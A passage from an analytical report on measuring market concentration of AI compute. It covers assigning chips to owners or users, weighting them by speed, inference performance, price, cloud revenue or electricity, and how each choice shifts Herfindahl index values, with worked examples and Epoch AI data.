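Leaving such a fleet out can raise the index considerably. If the largest of the four invented providers rents out none of its compute, an index of rentable compute covers only the other three. Their shares become 50, 33 and 17%, and the HHI rises from 3,000 to 3,889 (own calculation). The concentration of compute overall is unchanged, but developers have one fewer provider to rent chips from.

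SpaceX is a good reason not to ignore captive fleets altogether. Until May 2026, its Colossus data centres served only its own AI lab. It then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, about 325,000 Nvidia chips, for $1.25 billion a month, according to The Next Web, citing SpaceX's filing. Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips starting in October. An index of rentable compute would have shown a large new provider, even though most of these chips were already running. Meta may begin selling capacity too.

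A time series needs the user of a data centre on each date, which may not be the user today. Epoch AI's table of record-breaking data centres has separate columns for owner and user, but it lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, about 20 months before the rental began.

For most purposes, it makes sense to keep captive fleets in the main index, which covers capacity that a company could redirect, and to publish a second index for compute that customers can rent now.

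### Google's divided fleet

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Epoch AI assumes 3.4 million of them were running. Google's finance chief said around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. But that half includes some of DeepMind's work, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models through Google Cloud.

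Epoch AI's central guess is that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half. DeepMind's share of the whole is then 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46% (interval 32 to 67%), or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. Google hasn't said whether its "half" refers to chips, electricity, money or speed.

Even the user rule therefore gives two figures for Google, depending on who counts as the user. The AI lab had 1.6 million, while the whole company, including search and advertising, had about 2.3 million (own calculation: the running fleet minus the part of the cloud half that DeepMind did not use). The lab is the better unit for questions about who can build advanced models, but the whole company seems better for questions about corporate power, since its management can move chips from advertising to research.

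### When one cloud company rents from another

Cloud companies also rent from one another. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, and then rents them to its own customers. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, had about 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. A single customer, almost certainly Microsoft, supplied 72% of its revenue that year. An analyst who added up the capacity each company says it offers could count many of CoreWeave's chips twice.

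If the smallest invented provider leases its 10% to the largest and both report it, the reported fleets are 50, 30, 20 and 10 units, which add up to 110 instead of 100. The HHI is then 3,223 (own calculation), compared with 3,000 under the owner rule and 3,800 under the user rule.

Counting each chip at only one point in the chain prevents double counting. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) assigns Nvidia chips to an "owner/operator" and doesn't count them again for tenants. However, the combined label leaves unclear which company the chips should be assigned to when the owner and operator are different.

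Double counting can also inflate the total. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "Other" category, so it had counted them twice. The mistake added around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, to the world total. For every owner whose chips were counted correctly, the calculated share was therefore too small by a factor of 1.05, and its contribution to the HHI was about 9% too low (own calculation: 1 − 1/1.05²).

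### What the total includes

Epoch AI's total covers only specialised AI chips. Its ownership data include Nvidia and AMD graphics processors and chips designed by Google, Amazon and Huawei. They leave out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which are far fewer. A total that covered all servers would measure general computing capacity rather than AI capacity, since a company can have millions of ordinary processors for storing files and running websites but little capacity to train a large model.

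The total also depends on when a chip starts to count. For most companies, Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker records the sale, which can happen when the chip reaches the firm that assembles the servers. For xAI, it relies mainly on capacity that is already running, which makes xAI's share somewhat too small compared with the hyperscalers'. Including chips that are waiting for power or installation raises CoreWeave's total at the end of 2025 from 781,000 to 852,000 H100-equivalents.

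Plans are a much weaker basis for an index. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Oracle would buy 400,000 of Nvidia's newer chips for Abilene. The campus had about 100,000 that September, and the 400,000-chip phase was still unfinished in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a deal for up to 5 gigawatts, more than three times the capacity Anthropic was thought to have from all suppliers a few months earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that another 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, due from 2027, depend on Anthropic's commercial performance. Such plans belong in a forecast, separate from counts of the chips that companies already have.

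### The stock and this quarter's additions

An index can measure the whole stock of chips or only those added in a given period. A provider's share of the stock is the average of its share of the old chips and its share of the new ones, weighted by the compute in each group. A change in who is buying therefore shows up fully in each provider's share of new chips, but only partly in its share of the stock.

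In this invented example, the stock starts at 100 units, with the usual shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. Each year, the largest provider takes 70% of new compute and the other three take 10% each. Additions are 100 units in the first year and grow 2.5-fold each year after that. No chips retire.

| Year | Units added | Stock at year end | HHI of additions | HHI of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | – | 3,000 |
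| 1 | 100 | 200 | 5,200 | 3,750 |
| 2 | 250 | 450 | 5,200 | 4,469 |
| 3 | 625 | 1,075 | 5,200 | 4,877 |

The index of additions reaches 5,200 in the first year, and the index of the stock is still rising toward that level two years later. Fast growth opens the gap quickly, because a large purchase can sharply change the index of additions before it has much effect on the stock's, but it also helps the stock's index catch up. If additions stayed at 100 units a year, the stock's index would reach only 4,388 in the third year.

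The growth rate in the example is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions to the world's AI compute have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the compute in place at the end of that year had arrived during it.

Additions also fluctuate from quarter to quarter. The compute in Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. One delivery can therefore make a provider look dominant in a single quarter. Adding up four quarters gives a steadier early signal.

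### Why cloud revenue gives different shares

Figures for cloud revenue are easier to obtain than figures for chips, so they often stand in for capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together took 67% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from Synergy Research Group (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*). In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business earned $46 billion (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*), or 27% of a $168 billion market (own calculation). That was the largest share of any company, but Google had the most AI compute at the end of 2025.

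The difference arises partly because captive compute, such as Meta's fleet and the half of Google's that serves its own products, earns no cloud revenue. Cloud revenue also includes payments for storage, databases and ordinary servers.

Price differences between contracts are another problem. Google's deal with SpaceX costs $920 million a month for chips that Epoch AI puts at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour (own calculation, assuming 730 hours a month). For Meta's long contracts at the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumes $1.20 to $1.50 per hour. At those prices, a dollar paid to SpaceX buys about a third as much compute as a dollar paid under one of Meta's contracts.

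Measuring capacity by revenue can also count a chip twice. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX both entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic sells access to models that run partly on SpaceX's chips. If the list includes both what Anthropic pays SpaceX and what customers pay Anthropic, revenue from the same chips is counted under both companies.

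### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on the question being studied. A developer can train a model on rented chips, so counting chips by user suits questions about who can build advanced AI. But users can lose access to chips they rent, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as Forlini reports, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own compute needs first. A study of that risk should count chips under the companies that control them.

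| Question | Assign each chip to | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Who can train and run the most advanced models now? | User | Installed AI chips, including captive ones |
| Who could ration developers' access to compute? | Company that controls the chip, as in Epoch AI's ownership data | Installed AI chips, including captive ones |
| How much choice do customers have when renting? | Cloud company that deals with the customer | Installed chips available to outside customers |
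| Who would have to admit an inspector or switch the machines off? | Operator | Installed AI chips |
| Who would lose money if chips fell in value? | Legal owner | Delivered chips, including those in storage |
| Is control of compute becoming more concentrated? | Company that controls the chip | Additions over four quarters, beside the stock |

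## Adding unlike chips together: operations, inference performance and money

Once every chip has a provider, the analyst still has to add together chips of very different power. Google's TPU v5e has about a fifth of the peak speed of an H100, while its later TPUv7 has more than twice an H100's speed. Adding them requires a weight, a number that fixes how much one chip of each type counts. If provider *i* holds *n*ᵢⱼ chips of type *j*, and each chip of that type has the weight *w*ⱼ, the provider's capacity and share are

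$$C_i = \sum_j w_j\, n_{ij} \qquad\qquad s_i = \frac{C_i}{\sum_k C_k}$$

If every weight is 1, the formula counts chips. If the weights are the chips' speeds, it gives total operations per second, and if they are prices, it gives the total price. Each chip's electricity use can also serve as its weight.

### When a change of weight moves the index

Suppose an analyst replaces the old weights with new ones, and let *r*ⱼ be the new weight of chip type *j* divided by its old weight. Each provider's new capacity is then

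$$C'_i = \sum_j r_j\, w_j\, n_{ij} = \bar r_i\, C_i$$

where *r̄*ᵢ is the average of *r* across that provider's fleet, with each chip type counted in proportion to its old capacity. The total changes by the average across all fleets, *r̄* = Σ*s*ᵢ*r̄*ᵢ. Dividing one by the other gives the new share:

$$s'_i = s_i \times \frac{\bar r_i}{\bar r}$$

Changing the weight therefore multiplies each provider's share by its own average divided by the overall average. When the largest of the four invented providers had chips twice as fast as the others', its average was 2 and the overall average was 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, so its share rose from 40% to 40% × 2/1.4, or about 57%.

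The same formula works for chip designers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia accounted for about half of the AI chips sold by late 2025 but over 66% of their computing capacity. The average Nvidia chip was therefore about 1.3 times as powerful as the average AI chip, and nearly twice as powerful as the average chip from other designers (own calculations).

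If all providers own the same mix of chips, every *r̄*ᵢ equals *r̄*, so the shares and the index stay the same even if the new weight is a poor measure of what the chips can do. Replacing the H100 with another reference chip also has no effect, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

The formula also bounds the error when an analyst doesn't know exactly what each provider owns. If *r* varies by at most a factor of 1.2 across chip types, no provider's share can change by more than a factor of 1.2. Two weights that give chips nearly the same relative values will therefore produce nearly the same index.

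### H100-equivalents

Most public estimates of AI compute weight each chip by its peak speed and express the total in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. A TPUv7's peak is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

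An "8-bit" format uses eight binary digits to store each number. Fewer digits make a number less precise but faster to process, and halving the digits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that leading labs now use them widely to train and run models. "Dense" means the chip performs every multiplication. Chipmakers also advertise higher "sparse" speeds, which assume the chip can skip some multiplications by zero.

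For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit speed, which gives them a low weight. A chip with half the H100's 16-bit speed and no 8-bit mode would count as a quarter of an H100, because the H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit (own calculation). That makes sense if developers want 8-bit arithmetic, but if the work needs 16-bit precision, the chip is worth half an H100.

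### Total processing performance, a weight in American law

American export controls already use a weight of this kind, called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format, using whichever format gives the highest result. The H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. In the October 2023 version of the rules, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence to be exported to China.

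TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that runs twice as fast each time the number of bits halves has the same TPP in every format. Epoch AI finds that using TPP instead of 8-bit speed therefore usually makes little difference. Nvidia's GB300 is an exception, because its 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed. It counts as roughly 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed but 3.8 by TPP (own calculation from Nvidia's specifications). Switching to TPP would raise the shares of providers with many GB300s.

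A legal threshold also gives designers a reason to make useful chips that score low on the measure it uses. Nvidia designed the H20 around the export controls. Its peak speed is only about 15% of the H100's, for a TPP of about 2,370 (own calculation), but it can read from its memory faster than an H100 can. An index weighted by TPP or 8-bit speed would therefore greatly understate the capacity for running models of a Chinese company with a large stock of H20s.

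### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed is the rate at which a chip could do arithmetic if nothing slowed it down. Memory often slows it down, because the chip can't use numbers until they arrive from memory. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, but Epoch AI counts each H200 as one H100 because their peak speeds match.

Large models don't fit on a single chip, so several chips share the work and constantly exchange results. Fast links between them can matter as much as the chips. Nvidia sells its newer chips in racks called NVL72, which join 72 of them closely enough to work almost as one machine. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX v2*, a set of speed tests on real models, found that a GB200 NVL72 delivered up to 55 times the performance of H100s when each user received 75 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. A GB200 chip's peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times that of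 an H100.

That 55-fold gap would be a poor general weight because it is the largest SemiAnalysis found for this pair, at a speed that suits the newer system. The number format also matters a lot. In the tests, a GB300 NVL72 was up to 65 times as fast as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times as fast when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers.

A chip needs good software to get close to its peak speed. AMD's MI300X counts as 1.3 H100s on paper, but SemiAnalysis urged AMD to make the techniques that speed up its chips work together. A provider with AMD chips may get less from each H100-equivalent than one with Nvidia chips, at least until the software improves.

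*The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* makes the more radical objection that a FLOP on one kind of chip is a different unit of work from a FLOP on another. Its example is a FuriosaAI chip that performs tensor contractions, a more general operation than the matrix multiplications most AI chips are built around, and so gets more computation out of each piece of data it fetches. This is a good reason to measure how chips move data, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic differs, since a multiplication gives the same result on either chip.

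Epoch AI's totals include retired chips, but it expects this to have little effect because the stock is growing so quickly. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it has since 2022, chips more than two years old make up about 9% of it (own calculation: 1/3.3²). But a provider that bought early could have a much larger proportion of old chips, and the index would overstate its share.

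An old chip can still be useful, though. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip did. The think tank IFP reports that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still relied mainly on Hopper, the Nvidia chip generation that includes the H100.

Despite these gaps, peak speed is a reasonable weight for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. Epoch AI considers its H100 conversions most accurate for that purpose. They are less reliable for inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

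### Why inference needs a different weight

A model produces text one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory. A model with 70 billion one-byte parameters needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, or 1.4 × 10^11 in total. An H100 could finish these in 0.07 milliseconds at its 8-bit peak, but reading the 70 gigabytes of parameters at its memory speed of 3.35 terabytes a second takes about 21 milliseconds. With one user, the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

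Serving many users together reduces the waste, because a single pass through the parameters can produce one token for each of them. In this simplified example, arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters with about 300 users (own calculation, ignoring the memory that stores each user's text). But everyone waits longer when the group is large.

Inference performance depends on how busy the system is. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. Total output differed 61-fold, so a chip weight based on one test shouldn't be combined with a weight based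 on the other.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index scores chips in GB300-equivalents (Nexithon Technologies). The switch to a new reference chip does not affect providers' shares, but changes in chips' scores relative to one another can alter those shares a great deal.

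An inference weight also has to assume a particular kind of work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, for example, estimates how many requests the world's 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s could handle if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, and gave each user at least 35 tokens a second. Each request produces 1,000 tokens from an input of 8,000 tokens for general use, or 25,000 or 128,000 for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. A different model, input length or minimum speed could change which chips look best.

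Li combined the index with Epoch AI's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The average capacity to run agents per unit of 8-bit compute therefore rose 77% (own calculation: 4.6/2.6).

The new chips must have improved by more than that average. If both growth figures describe the whole stock and no chips were retired, buyers added 1.6 times the 8-bit compute and 3.6 times the inference capacity that existed at the start of the year. The added chips therefore had 3.6/1.6 = 2.25 times as much inference capacity per unit of 8-bit compute as the starting stock (own calculation).

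A gap of that size could easily change how providers rank. If one provider had 100 units of 8-bit compute in older chips, and another had 60 units in newer chips that were 2.25 times as good at inference per unit, the second would have less 8-bit compute but more inference capacity, equivalent to 135 units of the older chips.

| Weight (own calculations) | Older fleet | Newer fleet | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
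| 8-bit compute | 100 units (62.5%) | 60 units (37.5%) | 5,313 |
| Inference performance | 100 units (42.6%) | 135 units (57.4%) | 5,111 |

The newer fleet goes from well behind to well ahead. It would lead on inference with more than 45 units of 8-bit compute. Yet the HHI falls by only about 200 points, because two providers have nearly swapped shares and the index doesn't depend on which provider holds which share. Comparing only the index values would make the choice of weight seem to matter little, so an analyst who tries several weights should publish the shares too.

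Inference weights would favour whoever bought their chips most recently, and anyone whose chips have unusually fast memory or links. They suit a study of who can serve AI to large numbers of people, but 8-bit compute is the better choice for studying who can train the largest models.

### Purchase cost

Weighting each chip by its price would put different chips in a common unit, and a provider's capacity would be the amount it spent on its fleet. This would understate the capacity of companies that design their own chips, because they pay much less for the same computing speed.

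The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for chips sold in 2024. Speed is the number of H100-equivalents divided by the number of chips, and the last column is the price divided by the speed (own calculations).

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | $4,059 | $4,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | $12,500 | $9,500 |
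| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | $20,000 | $25,900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | $12,000 | $80,000 |

Google's and Amazon's chips look extremely cheap partly because their prices are measured differently from Nvidia's. Nvidia's price includes its profit. For Google and Amazon, Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners, which usually have lower margins than Nvidia. An outside buyer would probably have had to pay much more for the same chips.

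A cost-weighted index therefore makes companies with in-house chips look smaller. Google's TPU v6e accounted for about 6% of spending on AI chips in the second quarter of 2025 but about 19% of the performance bought, measured by TPP (own calculations from Epoch AI's data). Epoch AI attributes Google's position as the largest owner of AI compute at the end of 2025 to its TPUs, so ranking companies by spending could put another company first.

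A chip's price can also change when the chip itself does not. Epoch AI priced TPUs at Google's procurement cost while Google was the only direct buyer. When outside customers such as Anthropic buy them, Epoch AI intends to use the average price across all customers. TPUs in Google's own data centres would then be assigned a higher value than identical ones were before.

The date of purchase causes a similar problem. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, and newer chips offer more speed for the money. Epoch AI calculates that chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. If one provider spent $10 billion on chips in 2024 and another spent the same amount in 2025, each at that year's average performance per dollar, they would have equal shares by cost and an HHI of 5,000. By performance, their shares would be 34% and 66%, and the HHI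 would be 5,489 (own calculation).

If today's price per unit of performance is the same for everyone, valuing each chip at what it would cost to buy the same performance today gives the same shares as measuring performance directly, because each chip's value is proportional to its performance. Actual spending is still the right measure of who has invested the most or who has the most to lose.

### Cloud revenue

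Weighting by cloud revenue creates a deeper problem, because a chip's weight then depends on its owner as well as its type. Contract prices vary, and chips that companies keep for their own use earn no cloud revenue, so two providers with identical fleets can have different revenue shares. If each chip type had a single weight, their shares would be equal.

Revenue also values in-house chips differently from procurement cost. A TPU that Google rents out is valued at what the customer pays, including Google's margin, which avoids the low value that procurement cost gives it.

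A comparison of two hypothetical providers can show how far cost and revenue diverge. Each has 100,000 H100-equivalents, one entirely in H100s and the other entirely in TPU v6e chips of its own design. The H100 owner rents out its whole fleet and the TPU owner rents out half, at the same price per H100-equivalent.

| Weight (own calculations) | H100 owner | TPU owner | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 48% | 52% | 5,007 |
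| Peak 8-bit speed | 50% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Purchase cost | 85% | 15% | 7,465 |
| Cloud revenue | 67% | 33% | 5,556 |

The market looks almost like a monopoly when measured by cost. The providers' computing capacity hasn't changed, so the extra 2,465 points come entirely from what each company paid for its chips.

### Capacity and work done

All the performance weights above measure capacity, or what a fleet could do. The work it actually does over a period also depends on utilisation, the average fraction of peak speed it achieves, counting idle time as zero. If provider *i* has capacity *C*ᵢ in FLOP/s and utilisation *u*ᵢ, it does *u*ᵢ*C*ᵢ*T* FLOP of work in *T* seconds.

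Utilisation changes the shares just as a new weight does. Each provider's share of the work is its share of capacity multiplied by *u*ᵢ/*ū*, where *ū* is the average across all capacity. Suppose the largest of the four invented providers achieves 30% utilisation and the others achieve 60%. The average is 48%, so the largest provider's share falls from 40% to 25%, while the others' shares rise to 37.5, 25 and 12.5%. The HHI falls from 3,000 to 2,813 (own calculation), and the provider with the second-largest capacity now has the largest share of the work.

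Capacity is usually better for questions about power, because the owner of an underused fleet can start using more of it. Work done is better for questions about the past, such as who did the most training last year.

Training runs account for only part of that work. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's model Grok 4, one of the largest with a public estimate, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. SpaceXAI's fleet of about 635,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at its 16-bit peak, so a run of that size would use 2.5% of the year's capacity. Even if the fleet averaged a third of its peak speed, the run would use less than 8% of the computation it performed that year (own calculations). The rest could go to experiments, other models and users' requests.

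Published figures on training compute are also much less detailed than those on chips. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the estimated training FLOP of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models for each year. In the latest figures, which run to August 2026, models from the United States and China account for almost all of it. Poleg gives shares by country rather than by developer, and excludes models without a published estimate of training compute. Models from several countries count equally towards each one, whoever supplied the chips. Epoch AI's dataset on compute users names developers, but it combines training, research and inference.

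Even with complete data, annual shares of training compute would fluctuate with release dates. The compute used to train a frontier language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Suppose two developers follow that trend exactly and each release one model in the same year, one in January and the other in December. The December model would use about 4.4 times as much compute, so the developers' shares would be 19% and 81%, and the HHI would be nearly 7,000 (own calculation). An average over several years would be less sensitive to release dates, but the latest models would still account for most of it because compute is growing so fast.

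## Weighting by electricity and exergy

The weights described so far depend on an inventory of chips, which providers rarely publish. Providers disclose electricity figures more often, as OpenAI did for its data centres.

Power use is also much harder to hide than a chip order. Utilities meter it, and nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves as heat, through cooling equipment that usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks large sites through satellite images, public permits and other open sources.

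### Chip power, facility power and energy

A figure in megawatts can refer to the rated power of the chips, IT power, or facility power. A chip's rated power, or thermal design power, is roughly the most it can draw for a sustained period. IT power is the total for all computing equipment, including servers and network switches. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre shows how these figures can differ. The company's prospectus lists the first group of chips there as about 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* interprets this as the power of the servers alone, and estimates the IT power at 239 megawatts.

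| What the figure covers | First group of chips at Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| Rated power of the chips (own calculation, at about 1.2 kilowatts each) | 132 MW |
| Servers | 210 MW |
| All IT equipment | 239 MW |
| Whole facility (own calculation, adding 20 to 50%) | 287 to 359 MW |

The 20 to 50% in the last row is Epoch AI's usual range for the extra power a facility needs beyond its IT equipment. The whole facility would therefore draw between 2.2 and 2.7 times the rated power of its chips. As a general rule, Epoch AI puts this ratio at roughly two, but it uses 2.5 to estimate that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 need about 30 gigawatts. A multiplier of two would give 24 gigawatts (own calculation).

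The choice between multipliers of 2 and 2.5 doesn't affect a concentration index if every provider gets the same one, but mixing chip power with facility power does. Suppose the four invented providers have chips rated at 40, 30, 20 and 10 megawatts, but the largest reports facility power of 80 megawatts while the others report chip power. The HHI rises from 3,000 to 3,980, as it did when the largest provider's chips were twice as fast.

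IT power is usually the best of these measures for a compute index. Facility power gives a larger share to a provider with wasteful cooling. If two providers each had 100 megawatts of IT power, one with 20% overhead and the other with 50%, their shares of facility power would be 44% and 56% (own calculation). Rated chip power avoids this problem, but calculating it requires the chip counts that the analyst was trying to do without.

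Epoch AI estimates that data centres draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 100 megawatts of capacity would therefore use about 530 to 700 gigawatt-hours of energy a year (own calculation, multiplying average power by 8,760 hours). Annual energy use is a better measure of the work a fleet did than of the work it could do. It is a poor measure of either if some chips were idle, because idle chips still draw power.

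### From megawatts to operations

To convert power into computing capacity, let *P*ᵢ be a provider's power, *e*ᵢ its efficiency in FLOP/s per watt, and *ē* the average efficiency, with each provider counted in proportion to its power. The provider's capacity is *C*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ*P*ᵢ, so moving from power to FLOP/s alters its share in the same way as any other change of weight:

$$\frac{C_i}{\sum_k C_k} = \frac{P_i}{\sum_k P_k} \times \frac{e_i}{\bar e}$$

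A provider's share of FLOP/s is its share of power multiplied by the ratio of its efficiency to the average efficiency. If two providers have 100 megawatts each and one is twice as efficient, each has 50% of the power and the HHI for power is 5,000. The average efficiency is 1.5 times that of the less efficient provider, so the FLOP/s shares are 50% × 2/1.5 = 67% and 50% × 1/1.5 = 33%, and the HHI for FLOP/s is about 5,560.

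A power index understates concentration when the largest fleets are also the most efficient, and can overstate it when they aren't. For example, if the less efficient provider had 150 megawatts and the other had 100, the HHI would be 5,200 by power and 5,102 by FLOP/s, and the less efficient provider would rank first by power but second by FLOP/s (own calculation).

Real estimates for five large American sites, each with a different owner, allow a test. The power and compute figures come from Epoch AI. This report calculates the other figures by treating the five sites as the whole market.

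| Site (owner) | IT power | H100-equivalents | Relative efficiency | Share by power | Share by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1.08 | 28% | 30% |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 0.72 | 23% | 17% |
| Abilene (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1.13 | 19% | 21% |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | 770,000 | 1.04 | 15% | 16% |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 1.10 | 14% | 16% |

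The HHI is 2,135 by power and 2,153 by compute, so power is an excellent substitute for compute when calculating the index for this group. It is less reliable for individual companies' shares. Amazon, which deploys its own Trainium chips, loses more than a quarter of its share when the measure changes from power to compute, and falls behind Oracle.

The choice of measure can change which site ranks first. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, dated 6 November, gives Colossus 2 a lower figure of 946 megawatts, which puts New Carlisle at the top. But at that capacity Colossus 2 had about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, over a third more than New Carlisle.

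### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The error is much larger when providers can't buy the same chips. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity from the outside.

They started with satellite images, using the type, size and number of cooling units to work out how much heat each building could shed, and so how much IT power it could support. The campus's North zone has buildings nearly identical to the others but few cooling towers, so they left it out as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings remained, with cooling for 286 megawatts. They judged that three of the four were running, partly from water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" in images of the fans, a sign that the fans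 were moving.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies building capacity by a reported rack occupancy of about 76% and lists 170 megawatts for the three working buildings. To estimate the number of chips, Cottier and Bye assumed that each building held the mix Huawei was selling four months before it opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000).

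| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| H100-equivalents per kilowatt (own calculation) | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| Share of the two sites' power (own calculation) | 15% | 85% |
| Share of the two sites' compute (own calculation) | 7% | 93% |

Horinger has 18% as much power as Colossus 2 but only 7% as much compute. If these two sites were the whole market, the HHI would be 7,418 by power and 8,734 by compute. The results differ because Colossus 2 has more efficient chips. SpaceX's prospectus implies that the site has about 440,000 processors, so each processor uses about 1.4 times as much IT power as a chip at Horinger but does 3.5 times as much arithmetic (own calculation).

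None of this independently measures Huawei's efficiency, because the chip count came from the power estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision on 6 November that cut Horinger's power from 184 to 170 megawatts and its compute from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Compute per kilowatt stayed at 0.48, as expected when one figure is derived from the other. In its dataset of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI does the reverse and estimates power from the number of chips when the owner hasn't reported it. Those power estimates can't be used to check the chip counts independently.

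Power is an especially poor guide to a country's compute when chips are scarcer than electricity. China has abundant energy, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) argues that American export controls hold back Huawei's efforts to expand its computing capacity. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's site, The Strategist, objects to treating electricity generation as a measure of usable computing capacity.

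Totals for all data centres are an even worse measure of AI compute, because they include ordinary servers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, so China has at least 43% as much. But *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which gives China only 14% as much (own calculations). Power is also not always easy to establish. Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differed 15-fold.

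### What exergy measures

A megawatt of electricity and a megawatt of lukewarm water carry the same energy per second, but the electricity is far more useful. Exergy captures this difference. It is the maximum useful work that a system or an energy flow could deliver while coming into balance with its surroundings. Wall and Banhatti (2011), in *Exergy*, give the formula for a system:

$$E = U + p_0 V - T_0 S - \sum_i \mu_{0i} M_i$$

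*U* is the system's internal energy, *V* its volume, *S* its entropy and *M*ᵢ the amount of each substance in it. The surroundings have pressure *p*₀, absolute temperature *T*₀ and chemical potential *μ*₀ᵢ for each substance. A system with the same temperature, pressure and composition as its surroundings has no exergy, however much energy it contains.

For heat *Q* at a steady absolute temperature *T*, the formula reduces to

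$$E = Q\left(1 - \frac{T_0}{T}\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the Carnot efficiency, the largest fraction of the heat that any engine could turn into work. In principle, all of the energy in electricity can become work, so a megawatt of electricity is a megawatt of exergy, whether it came from a gas plant or a solar farm.

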